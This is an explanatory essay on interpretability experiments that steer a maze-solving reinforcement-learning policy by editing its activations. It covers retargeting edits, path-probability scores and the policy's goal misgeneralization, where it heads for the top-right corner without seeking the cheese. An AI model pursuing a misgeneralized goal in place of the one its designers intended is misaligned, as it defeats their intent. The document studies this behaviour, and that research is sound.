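The edit doesn't change the picture. The red dots in the team's animations are for human viewers, and the network never receives them. Any cheese stays where it is, and the game still gives the reward and ends the episode only when the mouse reaches the cheese, so nothing happens when the mouse reaches the target.

The shard theory team's *procgen-tools*, the code behind the project, makes such edits with *hooks*. A hook is a small function that the program runs whenever a particular layer produces its output. It receives the output, changes it, and hands it on to the next layer. The weights never change, so removing the hook restores the original agent. (The code sometimes calls these edits "patching". Its documentation admits that this is a mistake, because patching means inserting activations taken from another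 forward pass.)

### From maze squares to activations

Mini and colleagues map one grid onto the other linearly. Each maze square spans 16/25 = 0.64 of a cell in the activation grid. If x is the square's column, counting from 0 at the left, then its centre lies in the cell with column number

⌊0.64 × (x + 0.5)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. Rows work the same way, counting from the top. (A different rounding rule would shift some targets by one cell.)

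In a 13×13 maze, which has six squares of wall on each side, the top-left corner is in column 6 and row 6 of the full grid. Since 0.64 × 6.5 = 4.16, which rounds down to 4, the activation to overwrite for that target is in column 4 and row 4 of channel 55. For the square immediately to the right, the column is 0.64 × 7.5 = 4.8, which also rounds down to 4, so both targets use the same activation. Only 64 activations cover the maze's 97 open squares.

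Sharing an activation with the next square along a corridor does little harm, because the mouse passes through both. Walls are a bigger problem, because two parallel corridors separated by a single wall are only two squares, or 1.28 cells, apart. They get separate activations, but the next convolution mixes each activation with its immediate neighbours. That spreads the edit over three cells, or about 4.7 maze squares, which is wide enough to cover both corridors and the wall. The third IMPALA block then shrinks the grid to 8×8, where the two corridors are just 0.64 of a cell apart.

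This should be less of a problem with real cheese, which affects many activations at once. Their relative sizes can change when the cheese moves by a fraction of a cell, and a single clamped activation doesn't provide that detail.

Another of the team's experiments suggests that the network represents location fairly coarsely at this layer. They computed the difference that cheese makes to the activations and subtracted it, which made the mouse ignore the cheese most of the time. A difference computed in one maze often worked in another, as long as the cheese's positions in the two mazes differed by no more than two squares (the distance between parallel corridors) in each direction.

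A mouse that ends up in the corridor next to the target after the edit may therefore have navigated competently towards an imprecisely specified location. A score that counts only the exact route to the target as a success would record this as a failure.

### Why the value is so large

Mini and colleagues chose +5.5 by hand after trying a range of strengths on one maze, seed 0. Real cheese normally produces values of about 0.6 in channel 55, so the clamped value is roughly nine times as high. They used a high value because it worked better.

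The clamp probably needs the extra strength to outweigh activations that still mark the cheese's real position. If there is cheese in the maze, the other ten cheese-tracking channels mark it, and so does channel 55, where the edit has changed only one of 256 numbers.

Mini and colleagues point out that conflicting cheese positions in channels 55 and 88 might have seriously damaged the agent's ability to navigate if it used the cheese to work out where the top-right corner was. In their examples, the agent still walks sensibly, either to the target or to its usual destination.

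Some edits disrupt the network more than this one. When the team added random numbers about as large as the changes that cheese causes to the whole layer, the mouse's moves became somewhat incoherent. That isn't a close comparison, because the noise altered all 32,768 activations. A better control would be to write +5.5 at the same position in a channel that doesn't track the cheese.

### Editing other channels

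The team tried several versions of the edit:

| Edit | Channels | Value at the target | Activations changed | Share of the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single activation | 55 | +5.5 | 1 | 0.003% |
| Whole channel | 55 | +5.6, with −0.2 everywhere else | 256 | 0.8% |
| "Effective" channels | 8, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 113 | +2.3 | 7 | 0.02% |
| All cheese-tracking channels | all eleven | +1.0 | 11 | 0.03% |

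The whole-channel version works about as well as editing the single activation. Versions that edit more channels need a weaker edit to each one, which makes sense if the later layers add up evidence from several channels. Over 100 mazes, editing all eleven channels scored slightly better than editing channel 55 alone.

A channel can track the cheese everywhere in the picture and still be a poor means of steering the mouse. Clamping an activation in channel 88 has a very similar effect to clamping one in channel 55, but channel 42 affects the mouse only in certain parts of the maze, possibly including the top-right corner. The team said they didn't know how to use channel 42 reliably, and it is one of the four channels missing from the "effective" set, along with 7, 44 and 99.

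Mini and colleagues emphasise that they changed only one activation out of 32,768. This shows that the signal is concentrated in a known place, but when the information is about a single location, we should expect a small edit in the right place to matter. The cheese itself covers only six or seven of the 4,096 pixels in the network's input, about 0.16%, and that is enough to attract the mouse in most mazes.

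### Results in single mazes

The best-known demonstration is an animation in which the mouse heads for a red dot as the dot moves around the maze. In a note beside it, the team says they chose the animation to look cool and warns that some locations are harder to steer towards. The main text of Mini and colleagues' paper shows four more examples of the +5.5 edit. In three, the mouse ignores the real cheese and goes to the target, and in the fourth it fails to reach it.

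In seed 0, the edit works reliably for targets in the top half of the maze and less well for those in the bottom half. The unedited mouse stops well short of the top-right region in this maze, so its default behavior alone doesn't explain why it reaches targets near the top. However, the team tuned the edit's strength on this maze, so the results are probably better here than they would be in a maze the team hadn't used. The team thought the difference between top and bottom held in other mazes too, but hadn't yet measured it.

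Mini and colleagues also posted results from editing all the cheese-tracking channels together in three randomly generated mazes. They used the first three mazes they drew, without selecting for impressive results. They describe seed 45,874 as not very retargetable, while seed 72,660, a larger maze, seemed to them to allow greater control.

These three mazes were not selected, so they are more informative than the animation, but three is a tiny sample. If the edit fails in one of three mazes, a 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate runs from about 1% to 91%. The impression about maze size was also misleading, because later measurements over 100 mazes showed that retargeting became less successful as mazes grew.

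A reader asked how often the team could send the mouse to the top-left or bottom-right corner of the largest mazes. Turner hadn't run the statistics, but guessed about 50% for the top left and 14% for the bottom right, with around eleven activations changed. Both guesses are well below the three-quarters figure in a question he had asked readers before the results came out.

In a more demanding set of examples in the paper's appendix, Mini and colleagues clamped the activations from their four main examples at the same strength in fifteen mazes of the same size. The target therefore stayed in the same place while the walls changed. This helps to show whether a successful edit specifies a location, which would let the later layers work out a new route each time, or merely triggers a fixed sequence of turns, which would be useless in a maze with different walls.

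The results were mixed. Targets far from the top-right path were harder to reach, and the mouse often went to the top right instead. In some mazes, the most probable path didn't change. One clear success away from the top-right path is still enough to show that the network can use its navigation skills to reach a place with no cheese in it, but hand-picked examples can't show how often this happens.

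### Whether an abnormal value tests the normal mechanism

Even if the edit works reliably, a value of 5.5 might push the mouse toward the target by activating something in the later layers that real cheese never activates. The experiment would then show that the mouse can be steered, but reveal little about how the unedited agent finds cheese.

The concern applies to much of the research that edits activations. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) showed that several common methods push activations outside their natural range, and noted that some experiments multiply values by as much as 15. They call this harmless if later layers ignore the abnormal part, and "pernicious" if it activates hidden pathways that the network doesn't normally use.

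Using a smaller value doesn't fully solve the problem, because activations that are each in their normal range can still form an unnatural combination. Grant and colleagues give the example of two activations whose natural combinations fill a circle of radius r around zero. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on its edge, but taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so outside the circle. The eleven-channel edit at +1.0 is much gentler than +5.5, but it may also produce an unnatural combination. If the real cheese is still present, the network receives signals for cheese in two places, and no training maze had two pieces.

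How much this matters in practice is harder to judge. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in language models, so they knew which edits had succeeded by using those pathways. They tested whether the distance between edited and natural activations could identify these cases. On a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she", two standard distance measures did worse than chance. So the size of the maze clamp doesn't prove that it works abnormally, and a smaller clamp could still work abnormally.

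Liu and Chen instead test the later layers. They hold the units there within the range they normally have when the model gives the same output, and measure how much of the edit's effect remains. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia language models, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on individual units going outside that range. The share was about 30% in one experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, where the search for an edit had to avoid the directions most likely to carry the real signal. That setup is unusually artificial. The team editing the maze agent, by contrast, chose channels that visibly track the cheese.

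The same test would suit the maze network. A researcher could record the later activations with real cheese at the target, keep the edited network's activations within those ranges, and see whether the mouse still goes to the target. The swaps between mazes provide some indirect evidence, since they could redirect the mouse without exaggerating any values.

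## How likely edited agents were to follow the route to the new square

In March 2023, the evidence for retargeting came from a handful of mazes, and Turner had guessed about the rest. By October, Mini and colleagues had measured retargeting in the mazes from the first 100 seeds. They targeted every open square in turn and calculated how strongly the edited policy favoured the route to it. In 13×13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven cheese-tracking channels.

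The 65% and 70% figures are closer to the probability of making one correct move than to the rate of reaching the target, and most targets are many moves away.

### How the score works

Let s₀ be the mouse's starting square and s_t a target t steps away, with s₁, s₂ and so on as the squares between them on the direct route. Let aᵢ be the move from each square to the next, and π(aᵢ | sᵢ) the probability that the policy gives that move. The *normalized path probability* is

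P_path(s_t | π) = [π(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(a_{t−1} | s_{t−1})]^(1/t)

The product in the brackets is the probability that the mouse reaches the target without a wrong move or pause. Its t-th root is the geometric mean of the step probabilities, which gives a typical probability per step. A policy that gives every correct move a probability of 0.8 therefore scores 0.8 whether the target is 5 steps away or 50. Without the root, it would score 0.000014 for the target 50 steps away, and a map of the scores would mostly show distance.

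For one target, the calculation goes like this:

1. Remove the cheese from the maze and find the direct route from the start to the target.
2. Put the mouse on each square of the route except the last, and run the network with the edit for that target in place.
3. Note the probability of the correct next move each time.
4. Multiply these probabilities and take the t-th root.

The start square is an exception, because there are no moves to multiply. Its score is the probability of doing nothing there.

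The mouse never has to walk the route, and no actions are sampled, so luck plays no part in the score.

Skipping the rollouts also reduces the compute needed for a large survey. A 25×25 maze has 337 open squares, and 100 mazes contain roughly 13,500 targets if all the sizes are about equally common.

### The five conditions

Mini and colleagues calculated the score for every target under five conditions:

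- the unedited network
- channel 55 clamped at +5.5
- the seven "effective" channels clamped at +2.3
- all eleven cheese-tracking channels clamped at +1.0
- the unedited network with real cheese on the target square

In the three edited conditions, the clamp moves with the target. The other two conditions are for comparison. The unedited network shows how likely the mouse was to take the route without an edit, and the real-cheese condition shows how well the object the network was trained to find can steer it.

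The team removed the original cheese to reduce the variance of the results, which also made the task easier in one respect. In the paper's demonstrations, the edited mouse had to ignore real cheese elsewhere in the maze, while here the edit only had to overcome the mouse's other tendencies, such as its attraction to the corner. The October scores therefore don't measure how often the mouse would follow an edit when real cheese was present. Turner had guessed in March that retargeting might succeed more often if the team also used the cheese vector, which cancels most of the real cheese's effect.

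Mazes without cheese also differ from the network's training mazes, which all had cheese. It's unclear whether this raises or lowers the scores, but it affects every condition except the one with real cheese.

### More channels work better

Editing eleven channels instead of one raised the average score in 13×13 mazes by 0.048, which Mini and colleagues call a slight improvement. But small differences in this score can matter a lot because they compound over a route. If every step of a 20-step route improved from 0.647 to 0.695, the mouse would be about four times as likely to complete the route without a mistake.

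Editing eleven channels also worked better than editing one, even though the eleven-channel edit gave each activation a much smaller value. Mini and colleagues emphasise this result and take it as evidence that the network's cheese-seeking is spread over several circuits, and that finding more of them gives better control.

The total size of the edit doesn't seem to fully explain the eleven-channel edit's advantage. Its values add up to 11, while the seven-channel edit's add up to 16.1, yet the seven-channel edit scored lower. The total is only a crude measure, though, since later layers may weight each channel differently.

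The 13×13 averages probably come from only a few mazes. The paper's appendix shows examples from fifteen mazes of this size, eight of which have seeds below 100. One of the eight, seed 0, is the maze the team used to tune the edit's strength. The paper gives no error bars for the averages, but editing more channels also worked better in its results for other maze sizes.

The paper also gives only heatmaps for the unedited network in 13×13 mazes, with no average to subtract from 0.647, so we can't calculate how much the edit added. Some of the score certainly didn't come from the edit, because the unedited mouse already tends to follow the top-right path, which contains at least 25 of the 97 open squares in a 13×13 maze. If those 25 squares scored 0.9 each, the other 72 would average about 0.56 with channel 55 edited and 0.62 with all eleven channels edited. However, a separate comparison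 found that the edit raised scores on average at every distance from the top-right path.

### Real cheese works better still

None of the edits did as well as putting real cheese on the target. Mini and colleagues reason that if the eleven channels fed the network's only cheese-seeking circuits, editing them would probably have worked as well as moving the cheese. They conclude that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms that they didn't find.

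The team probably missed some channels that track the cheese, since they picked the eleven channels by eye. But the gap in scores is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because the edits also poorly imitate how cheese affects those eleven.

Real cheese changes a patch of activations in each channel, and the values vary between channels. The eleven-channel edit changes only one activation per channel and uses the same value for all of them. These differences alone could make the edit less effective than real cheese, even if the list of eleven channels were complete.

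A cleaner test would separate the two explanations. Researchers could run the network with real cheese on the target and save the activations of the eleven channels. They could then remove the cheese and run the network again with the mouse on the same square, inserting the saved activations. The eleven channels would hold exactly what real cheese produces, while the other 117 would hold what the network computes without cheese. If the mouse still followed the route less reliably than with real cheese, the other channels at that layer must also affect its route. If it followed the route equally reliably, the problem would be the hand-made edit. The swaps between mazes were similar to this test, but the donor mazes had different walls, which introduced other differences.

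### Why the score is not an arrival rate

Suppose a target is 20 steps away. On 17 of those steps the mouse is in a plain corridor and makes the right move with probability 0.97. The other three are junctions, where it takes the correct branch with probability only 0.3. The score is

(0.97¹⁷ × 0.3³)^(1/20) ≈ 0.81

which sounds good. But the chance of completing the direct route is 0.97¹⁷ × 0.3³, or about 1.6%. The many easy steps hide the three hard ones. To have a 50% chance of completing a 20-step route directly, the mouse would need a score of about 0.966.

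The table compares four imaginary mice on a route of this length.

| Probability of the correct move | Score | Chance of completing the direct route |
|---|---|---|
| 0.966 at every step | 0.97 | 50% |
| 0.97 at 17 corridor steps, 0.3 at three junctions | 0.81 | 1.6% |
| 0.7 at every step | 0.70 | 0.08% |
| 0.95 at 16 steps, 0.1 at four steps leading away from the target | 0.61 | 0.004% |

The average score of 0.695 isn't enough to calculate how often the mouse walks directly to its target, because that also depends on how the scores vary between squares. If all the targets were 20 steps away and each scored 0.695, the mouse would complete 0.07% of the routes directly. If half of them scored 0.98 and the other half 0.41, it would complete about 33%. The average is still an upper limit, because the chance of completing a route directly can't be higher than the route's score. In 13×13 mazes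 with all eleven channels edited, the mouse would therefore go directly to a randomly chosen target at most about 70% of the time.

### Mice that stray and come back

Completing the direct route is also a stricter test than reaching the target. The product in the formula counts any wrong step or pause as a failure, even though the mouse can still reach the target after either one, so it understates how often the mouse would arrive.

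A mouse that rarely follows a route without error can still almost always reach the end. If a mouse makes the correct move with probability 0.7 at every step and otherwise steps back, its chance of walking 20 steps without an error is less than one in a thousand. But it moves forward more often than back, so it would reach the end of a 20-step corridor after about 48 steps on average. Since an episode lasts up to 500 steps, it would almost always arrive.

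The mouse with the higher score, 0.81, chooses correctly at junctions only 30% of the time. If each wrong branch led to somewhere the mouse then stayed, it would reach the square at most 2.7% of the time (0.3³), however long the episode lasted. This is realistic, because the unedited agent settles in odd places in some mazes. So the mouse with the lower score could reach the square nearly always, while the one with the higher score hardly ever does. The outcome depends on how the policy behaves *off* the direct route, which the score doesn't measure.

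The score also doesn't measure what the mouse does after it reaches the target. If the target is halfway along the top-right path, a mouse that walks through it on the way to the corner gets full credit. Someone counting arrivals would have to decide whether passing through is enough or the mouse has to stay there. This problem doesn't arise with real cheese, because reaching it ends the episode.

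Mini and colleagues report no arrival rate from full rollouts of retargeted mice. The shard theory team's procgen-tools documentation describes notebooks for the behavioural statistics, the swaps between mazes and the subtraction of the cheese's effect, and code for running rollouts side by side, but no arrival data for retargeting. The closest substitute is still Turner's two guesses about the corners of the largest mazes. His earlier question to readers was also about where the mouse ends up, so the October scores don't answer it.

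*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, a follow-up on the same network, gives an example of such a count for a different edit. It put real cheese in the bottom-right corner of 1,000 mazes, each 15×15, and ran full rollouts in each maze with and without the edit. The edit set channel 121 in the last convolutional layer to zero, because high values there usually made the mouse go up. The unedited mouse found the cheese in 40% of the mazes and the edited mouse in 52%. Only the edited mouse succeeded in 15.7% of the mazes, and only the unedited mouse succeeded in 3.5%.

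The 40% is a more useful benchmark than 100%, because an edit that brought the mouse to an empty bottom-right corner in 40% of those mazes would be as effective as putting real cheese there.

### Corridors and dead ends

The October experiment gives some evidence about whether the edited mouse can find its way around walls. Any target off the top-right path lies in a side branch, so the mouse has to leave the path at one particular junction and choose correctly at any further junctions in the branch.

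Plain corridors are also a test, because the network has no memory. The mouse has to choose between forward and back from the current picture alone, and in a side branch its usual attraction to the top-right corner may pull it back the way it came. For example, suppose a mouse has a strong attraction to the corner and no other aim, and the target lies ten steps along the top-right path and then ten steps into a side branch. If the mouse makes the correct move with probability 0.97 on the path and 0.05 in the branch, it scores only 0.22. To get a high score for such a target, an edit has to change the policy's preferred direction on a series of squares.

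A high score for an individual target is good evidence of navigation. The averages are less convincing, because a mouse that was only drawn towards the target in a straight line could also score fairly well. For example, the last mouse in the table does well until the route leads away from the target for four steps, each of which it takes with probability 0.1. If those steps came in a row and the mouse otherwise turned back, it would usually still be stuck when its 500 steps ran out. Yet it scores 0.61, not far below the average for channel 55.

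The layout of the mazes adds to this problem. *Localizing goal misgeneralization* points out that, with rows and columns numbered from 0, squares with two even coordinates are always open and squares with two odd coordinates are always wall. Junctions can therefore occur only where both coordinates are even, and every second square on a route is a corridor square with two exits. At least half of the moves in a 20-step route involve no choice of branch, but they count as much in the score as the moves that do.

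### The tests that would settle it

Mini and colleagues could have scored the junctions separately without running the network again, because the calculation already produces a probability for every square on the route. They could have taken the geometric mean over junctions alone or reported the lowest probability on each route. Either score would reveal a mouse that reliably follows corridors but takes the wrong turn at a junction.

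The paper also doesn't report separate results for targets that are close in a straight line but far away by path. These best test whether the mouse is navigating to the target or just heading straight for it, but the heatmaps mix them with squares where heading straight for the target would work. This matters for this agent in particular because its pursuit of real cheese seems to depend partly on straight-line distance.

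The most direct test would be to change the maze's walls while keeping the edit fixed. Suppose the clamp marks a square and the edited mouse goes up at a junction to reach it. The test would close that route and open another that starts to the right. If the later layers compute a route to the marked square, the mouse should now go right. If the clamp merely makes "up" more likely at that junction, the mouse should still go up, into a dead end.

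No one on the team reported doing this. In the closest test, they kept the same clamps in fifteen mazes while changing all the walls, with mixed results. Because all the walls changed at once, it's hard to tell whether the mouse failed because it didn't respond to them or because the new target was farther from the top-right path.

With real cheese, the network appears to respond to a single wall. *Localizing goal misgeneralization* compared two mazes that differed in the position of one wall, which changed the correct move towards the cheese from up to right. The total activation of channel 121 fell from 36.7 to 1.9. So, at least in this pair of mazes, the last convolutional layer can register a change of route when the cheese stays where it is. Repeating the comparison with no cheese and a clamped activation would show whether the edit uses the same ability. A later study of a maze-solving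 network, *Exploring shard-like behavior* (2024), did experiment with empty mazes and chosen cheese positions, but it examined how far the cheese's influence reaches.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2026) traces the effect of obstacles in much more detail in a network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. It reports that negative activations at an obstacle spread backwards along the planned route and erase its last few steps, which lets an alternative route emerge.

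## Where retargeting failed, and why the corner kept its pull

When an edit fails in the examples from Mini and colleagues, the mouse usually walks to the top-right corner. Edits fail more often the farther the target is from the path to that corner.

### Scores fall with distance from the path

Mini and colleagues applied the seven-channel edit in the mazes from the first 100 seeds, without cheese, and measured how well it worked at different distances from the top-right path. At each distance, counted in steps, they averaged the normalized path probability (the typical probability of a correct step) over all open squares. The average is about 0.9 on the path itself, falls below 0.3 at 25 steps, and stays at about 0.2 out to 50 steps.

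A policy that chose among its five actions at random would score exactly 0.2 for every target, so by this measure the edited mouse does no better than chance at the far end of the longest branches. But it isn't moving at random, and it can score this low by competently going somewhere else.

The score also includes the steps along the top-right path, which the mouse tends to take anyway. Suppose a target lies 15 steps along the path and then 25 steps into a side branch, and the mouse makes each step on the path with probability 0.95. For the whole route to score 0.3, the typical probability of a correct step in the branch must be only 0.15. At most squares in the branch, the mouse is then more likely to do something other than continue towards the target.

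These averages could hide a lot of variation. If a quarter of the distant targets scored 0.8 and the rest scored close to zero, the average would also be 0.2. The far end of the curve probably depends on few mazes, because small mazes have no squares that far from the path. Mini and colleagues say this is why the curve gets noisier with distance. Squares deep in the same branch also share most of their route, so a single junction where the network rarely turns toward them can lower the scores of dozens of squares.

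### Why a low score can still be an improvement

Distant squares are also hard to reach without an edit. To allow for this, Mini and colleagues divided each edited score by the unedited policy's score for the same square. The average ratio stays above 1 at every distance, so on average the edit helps even where the scores are lowest.

A large relative improvement can leave the mouse with almost no chance of success. Suppose a target is 40 steps away and the edit raises its score from 0.15 to 0.2, a ratio of 1.33. Because the improvement applies at every step, the probability of walking the whole route without a mistake becomes about 100,000 times higher, but it is still about 1 in 10²⁸.

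The same thing can happen at a single junction. An edit that raises the probability of the correct turn from 0.05 to 0.3 makes that turn six times as likely, but the mouse will still usually go the other way. This probably explains why, in some of the mazes Mini and colleagues tested, the edit changed the probabilities but not the most likely path.

The ratio peaks at about 5 close to the path, but this may be largely because routes there are short, so it doesn't show that the edit changes behaviour most there. Suppose the unedited mouse takes a certain turn with probability 0.01, the edited mouse takes it with probability 0.9, and both make every other step correctly with probability 0.9. If the route has two steps, the edit multiplies the score by 9.5. If it has 20 steps, the same change multiplies the score by only 1.25, because the 19 unchanged steps dilute it.

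An average ratio above 1 also doesn't mean that the edit helped with every target. If it doubled the score for half of the targets and halved it for the rest, the average ratio would be 1.25. The paper doesn't report the share of targets whose scores went down.

### The far corners of the largest mazes

The direction of the target also seems to matter. In March 2023, Mini and colleagues reported that the edit worked reliably for targets in the upper right and less reliably elsewhere. The only figures for particular corners are Turner's off-the-cuff estimates for the largest mazes, about 50% for the top left and 14% for the bottom right. These estimates aren't based on statistics, so the 14% is much less precise than it looks.

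If the estimates are roughly right, the gap between the two corners is puzzling. In a 25×25 maze, each corner is 24 squares in a straight line from both the start and the top-right corner. The maze generator favours neither "up" nor "right", so on average both corners should be equally far from the top-right path. The fall in scores with distance therefore can't explain why one would be more than three times as easy to reach as the other. The network may have learned to treat the two directions differently, or Turner may have seen too few mazes to judge. The October scores cover every open square, so breaking them down by corner could show which is right, but the paper doesn't do this.

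Results with real cheese suggest that 14% may be too high. In *Localizing goal misgeneralization* (July 2023), Jan Betley used 15×15 mazes to test cheese in the bottom-right corner because the success rate in 25×25 mazes was extremely low. Real cheese also worked better overall than any of the edits, so if it hardly ever draws the mouse to the bottom right of the largest mazes, a clamp is unlikely to do so 14% of the time.

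Before any results came out, one reader of TurnTrout's prediction post was 75% confident that the team would not find a way to send the mouse to the top left or bottom right of very large mazes by changing less than 10% of activations. To count as a success, an edit had to get the mouse there at least 33% of the time, and within the average time it took to reach cheese in the top-right corner.

Turner's estimate is above the 33% threshold for the top left corner and below it for the bottom right. The forecast would therefore be wrong if the team needed to succeed at only one corner, but right if it needed to succeed at both. It remains unresolved because that condition is unclear and Turner's estimates had no time limit. The reader was equally confident that the unedited mouse would find real cheese in those corners less than 33% of the time, and Betley's remark about 25×25 mazes supports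 this for the bottom right.

Other readers gave probabilities for TurnTrout's broader question, whether the team could easily send the mouse to a range of squares in at least three-quarters of mazes. The eleven-channel edit changes 0.03% of the layer's activations, so the relevant answers are those for edits to at most 0.1%. Two readers, who left out the three-quarters threshold, gave 60% and 62%. Four others gave between 10% and 30%. Most of these readers evidently thought that such a small edit might work sometimes but probably not in most mazes. Nobody has reported how often edited mice reach the target square, so nothing published since contradicts them.

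### Do larger mazes help or hurt?

The team's reports conflict on how maze size affects retargeting. In March 2023, the team thought one larger maze allowed greater control, and Turner wrote that the agent tended to be less retargetable in smaller mazes, though he didn't know why. But in the October paper, the average score falls as mazes get larger, whether the team edited one, seven or eleven channels.

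The simplest explanation is that the March remarks were wrong, since they came from looking at examples and the October result comes from 100 mazes. But the two are also about different things. The October score averages over all open squares, and in a small maze most of those squares are on or near the top-right path.

| Maze | Open squares | Fewest squares on the top-right path | Share of open squares |
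|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 13×13 | 97 | 25 | 26% |
| 25×25 | 337 | 49 | 15% |

In a 3×3 maze, the path always covers five of the seven open squares, and the other two are at most two steps from it, so the unedited mouse would already score well for most open squares. A 25×25 maze has long side branches, where scores are low. The average score would therefore fall with maze size even if the edit worked equally well at any given distance from the path.

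Someone watching the mouse, as Turner did in March, is more likely to notice how much the edit *changes* its route. In a 3×3 maze, the mouse walks most of the maze on its way to the corner even without the edit, so a successful edit may look the same as no edit.

The edit is also too coarse for very small mazes. The three columns of a 3×3 maze share two columns of activations, and the next convolution spreads the effect of a clamp over most or all of the maze. This could make different targets hard to distinguish in the later layers. It might explain Turner's puzzle, but nobody has tested it.

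The March demonstrations also included real cheese, which Mini and colleagues removed for the October scores. In a small maze, the cheese is never far from the mouse, so it competes strongly with the clamp. Removing it may have made small mazes easier in October than in March.

These differences are large enough to explain the conflict. A larger maze may give the edit more room to change where the mouse goes, even though a randomly chosen square is harder to reach. Comparing the gain over the unedited policy across maze sizes would test this. The paper has the data for that comparison but reports the gain only by distance from the path.

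The fall in score with maze size probably isn't just an artifact of how the score is calculated, because one unlikely step lowers the score less on a longer route. A mouse that takes one step with probability 0.05 and the rest with probability 0.95 scores 0.46 on a 4-step route but 0.88 on a 40-step route. Large mazes have longer routes but lower scores, so the edited mouse must be making more mistakes in them, or worse ones. Betley's experience with real cheese in the bottom-right corner of 15×15 and 25×25 mazes also suggests this.

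### Strengthening the pull of the corner

In the largest mazes, then, even real cheese often loses to the corner. The team also found a way to make the corner's pull stronger. Grietzer had noticed that the mouse was more likely to go to the top right when it could get closer to the extreme top-right corner. Turner used this to construct a *top-right vector*, a set of numbers that he could add to the layer's activations. He did it in three steps:

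1. Take a maze and make a copy with an extra stretch of corridor, so that the mouse can reach a square higher up at the top right.
2. Run the network on both mazes with the mouse at the start, and save all 32,768 activations at the layer where the team made its other edits.
3. Subtract the original maze's activations from those of the copy.

He then added the resulting vector to the activations in every forward pass as the mouse moved through the original maze. In seed 0, the mouse reaches the corner with the vector added, whereas the unedited mouse stops well short of it. Across 100 mazes, Mini and colleagues found that adding the vector made the mouse more likely to turn towards the corner at the decision square.

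Subtracting the vector should have had the opposite effect, but it did almost nothing. "I wish I knew why," Turner wrote. (The formula in the main text of the paper has the two mazes the wrong way round, which would swap adding and subtracting. The paper's appendix and Turner's post both give the order above.)

The effect of adding the vector doesn't grow steadily with its size. In seed 0, Turner found that half the vector had a minor effect and the full vector a strong one. The mouse still behaved sensibly with ten times the vector, but with twenty times, the policy broke down and became much more likely to go down or left.

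Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks how much priority to give the corner, and that adding the vector raises this priority. Their hypothesis explains why adding the vector works, but its simplest form also predicts that subtracting the vector would lower the priority.

The team's *cheese vector*, the difference between the activations with and without cheese in the maze, shows the reverse asymmetry. Mini and colleagues found that adding this vector had little effect, but subtracting it reduced the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03. The mouse mostly headed for the top right instead.

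| Vector | Is the feature already in the maze? | Effect of adding | Effect of subtracting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | Yes | Little | Mouse mostly ignores the cheese |
| Top-right | No, a wall blocks the extra corridor | Mouse is drawn more to the corner | Little |

In both cases, the vector works when it changes whether a feature seems to be present. Grietzer suggested this for the cheese vector, since a stronger cheese signal may make no difference if the network already detects the cheese. The top-right vector may work the same way. The original maze has no extra corridor, so subtracting the signal for one leaves the network's information mostly unchanged.

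If this idea is right, subtracting the top-right vector should weaken the mouse's attraction to the corner in a maze that *does* have the extra corridor. Turner's post doesn't report that test. The idea can't be the full explanation, because Turner found that in another network, trained with the cheese in a different-sized region, adding the cheese vector did make the mouse seek the cheese more in seed 0.

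A reader of Turner's post proposed something similar, that the vector makes the network register a path to the corner but doesn't change how strongly it favours going there. Another reader suggested looking for the cause of the asymmetry in the next few layers. This would mean adding the vector in small positive and negative amounts and seeing where the outputs stop changing in proportion. If they flatten out on the negative side within a layer or two, subtraction probably loses its effect there.

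The top-right vector seems to partly mark a place in the image. When Turner moved the vector from seed 0 to seed 2, it also drew the mouse to the top right. But the vector from seed 1, a tiny maze, drew the mouse to the middle of the much larger seed 60. Small mazes sit in the middle of the image, so the top right of a tiny maze lines up with the middle of a large one. The top-right vector may therefore work partly by retargeting the mouse to a place it already tends to approach.

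These experiments show that the corner's pull depends partly on information in the same layer as the cheese-tracking channels. They don't provide a way to weaken that pull, which would be necessary for a clamp far from the corner to work.

### Channels that send the mouse up or right

Betley found channel 121, in the last convolutional layer, by comparing two mazes that differed by a single wall. The channel's total activation was high when the path to the cheese led up, and channel 73's was high when it led right. Other channels seemed to favour left or down, but Betley checked only these two in many random mazes.

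The two channels are reliable in mazes where the cheese is in its training region. Betley put the mouse on the decision square in 25×25 mazes and kept only the cases where the channel's total was above 30. When channel 73 was that high, the path to the cheese led right in 98% of cases, and the mouse's most likely move was also to the right in 98%.

With the cheese outside its training region, right was still the mouse's most likely move in 98% of the cases where channel 73 was high. But moving right led to the cheese in only 33% of those cases, and to the top-right corner in the other 67%. Similarly, when channel 121 was high, the mouse chose up about 95% of the time and usually missed the cheese. So the last layers respond to these channels in the same way wherever the cheese is, but when it is outside the training region, the channels often indicate the route to the corner instead.

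The comparison isn't perfectly fair because when the cheese is in its training region, the decision square also tends to be closer to both the cheese and the corner, which could itself make the channels more reliable. Betley says the extreme difference should probably be discounted somewhat for this. Still, channel 121 became less likely to indicate the way to the cheese as the cheese moved farther from the top right, as we would expect from the mouse's behaviour.

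Setting channel 121 to zero raised the mouse's success with cheese in the bottom-right corner from 40% to 52%. Betley expected a gain because the mouse rarely needs to go up to reach that corner, so a channel that sends it up should usually do harm. In about 190 of the 1,000 mazes, only the edited or only the unedited mouse succeeded, and in more than 80% of those it was the edited one, so luck can't explain the gain. (The four percentages that Betley gives for the possible outcomes add up to 98, so one of them must be slightly wrong, but an error of that size wouldn't change the result.)

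This shows that channel 121 makes the mouse go up, but not that the channel represents the corner as a goal, because weakening any tendency to go up should help a mouse whose target is at the bottom of the maze. Zeroing the channel would presumably do harm if the target were in the top left.

Channel 121 is also only a small part of the cause, since both mice missed the cheese in 42% of the mazes. In another test, Betley set 16 important channels to zero at once in one of the two original mazes. The policy changed a lot, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese, so the information about which way to go must be spread over many channels.

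Betley's explanation, a self-described wild guess, is that the mouse first learned to go to the corner because that was an easy way to get close to the cheese. Training then gradually taught it to go to the cheese itself, but ended once the mouse succeeded nearly every time, before the older habit had disappeared. Researchers could test this by retraining the network, saving copies along the way, and checking whether channels like 121 point to the corner before they point to the cheese.

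### From moved cheese to a moved clamp

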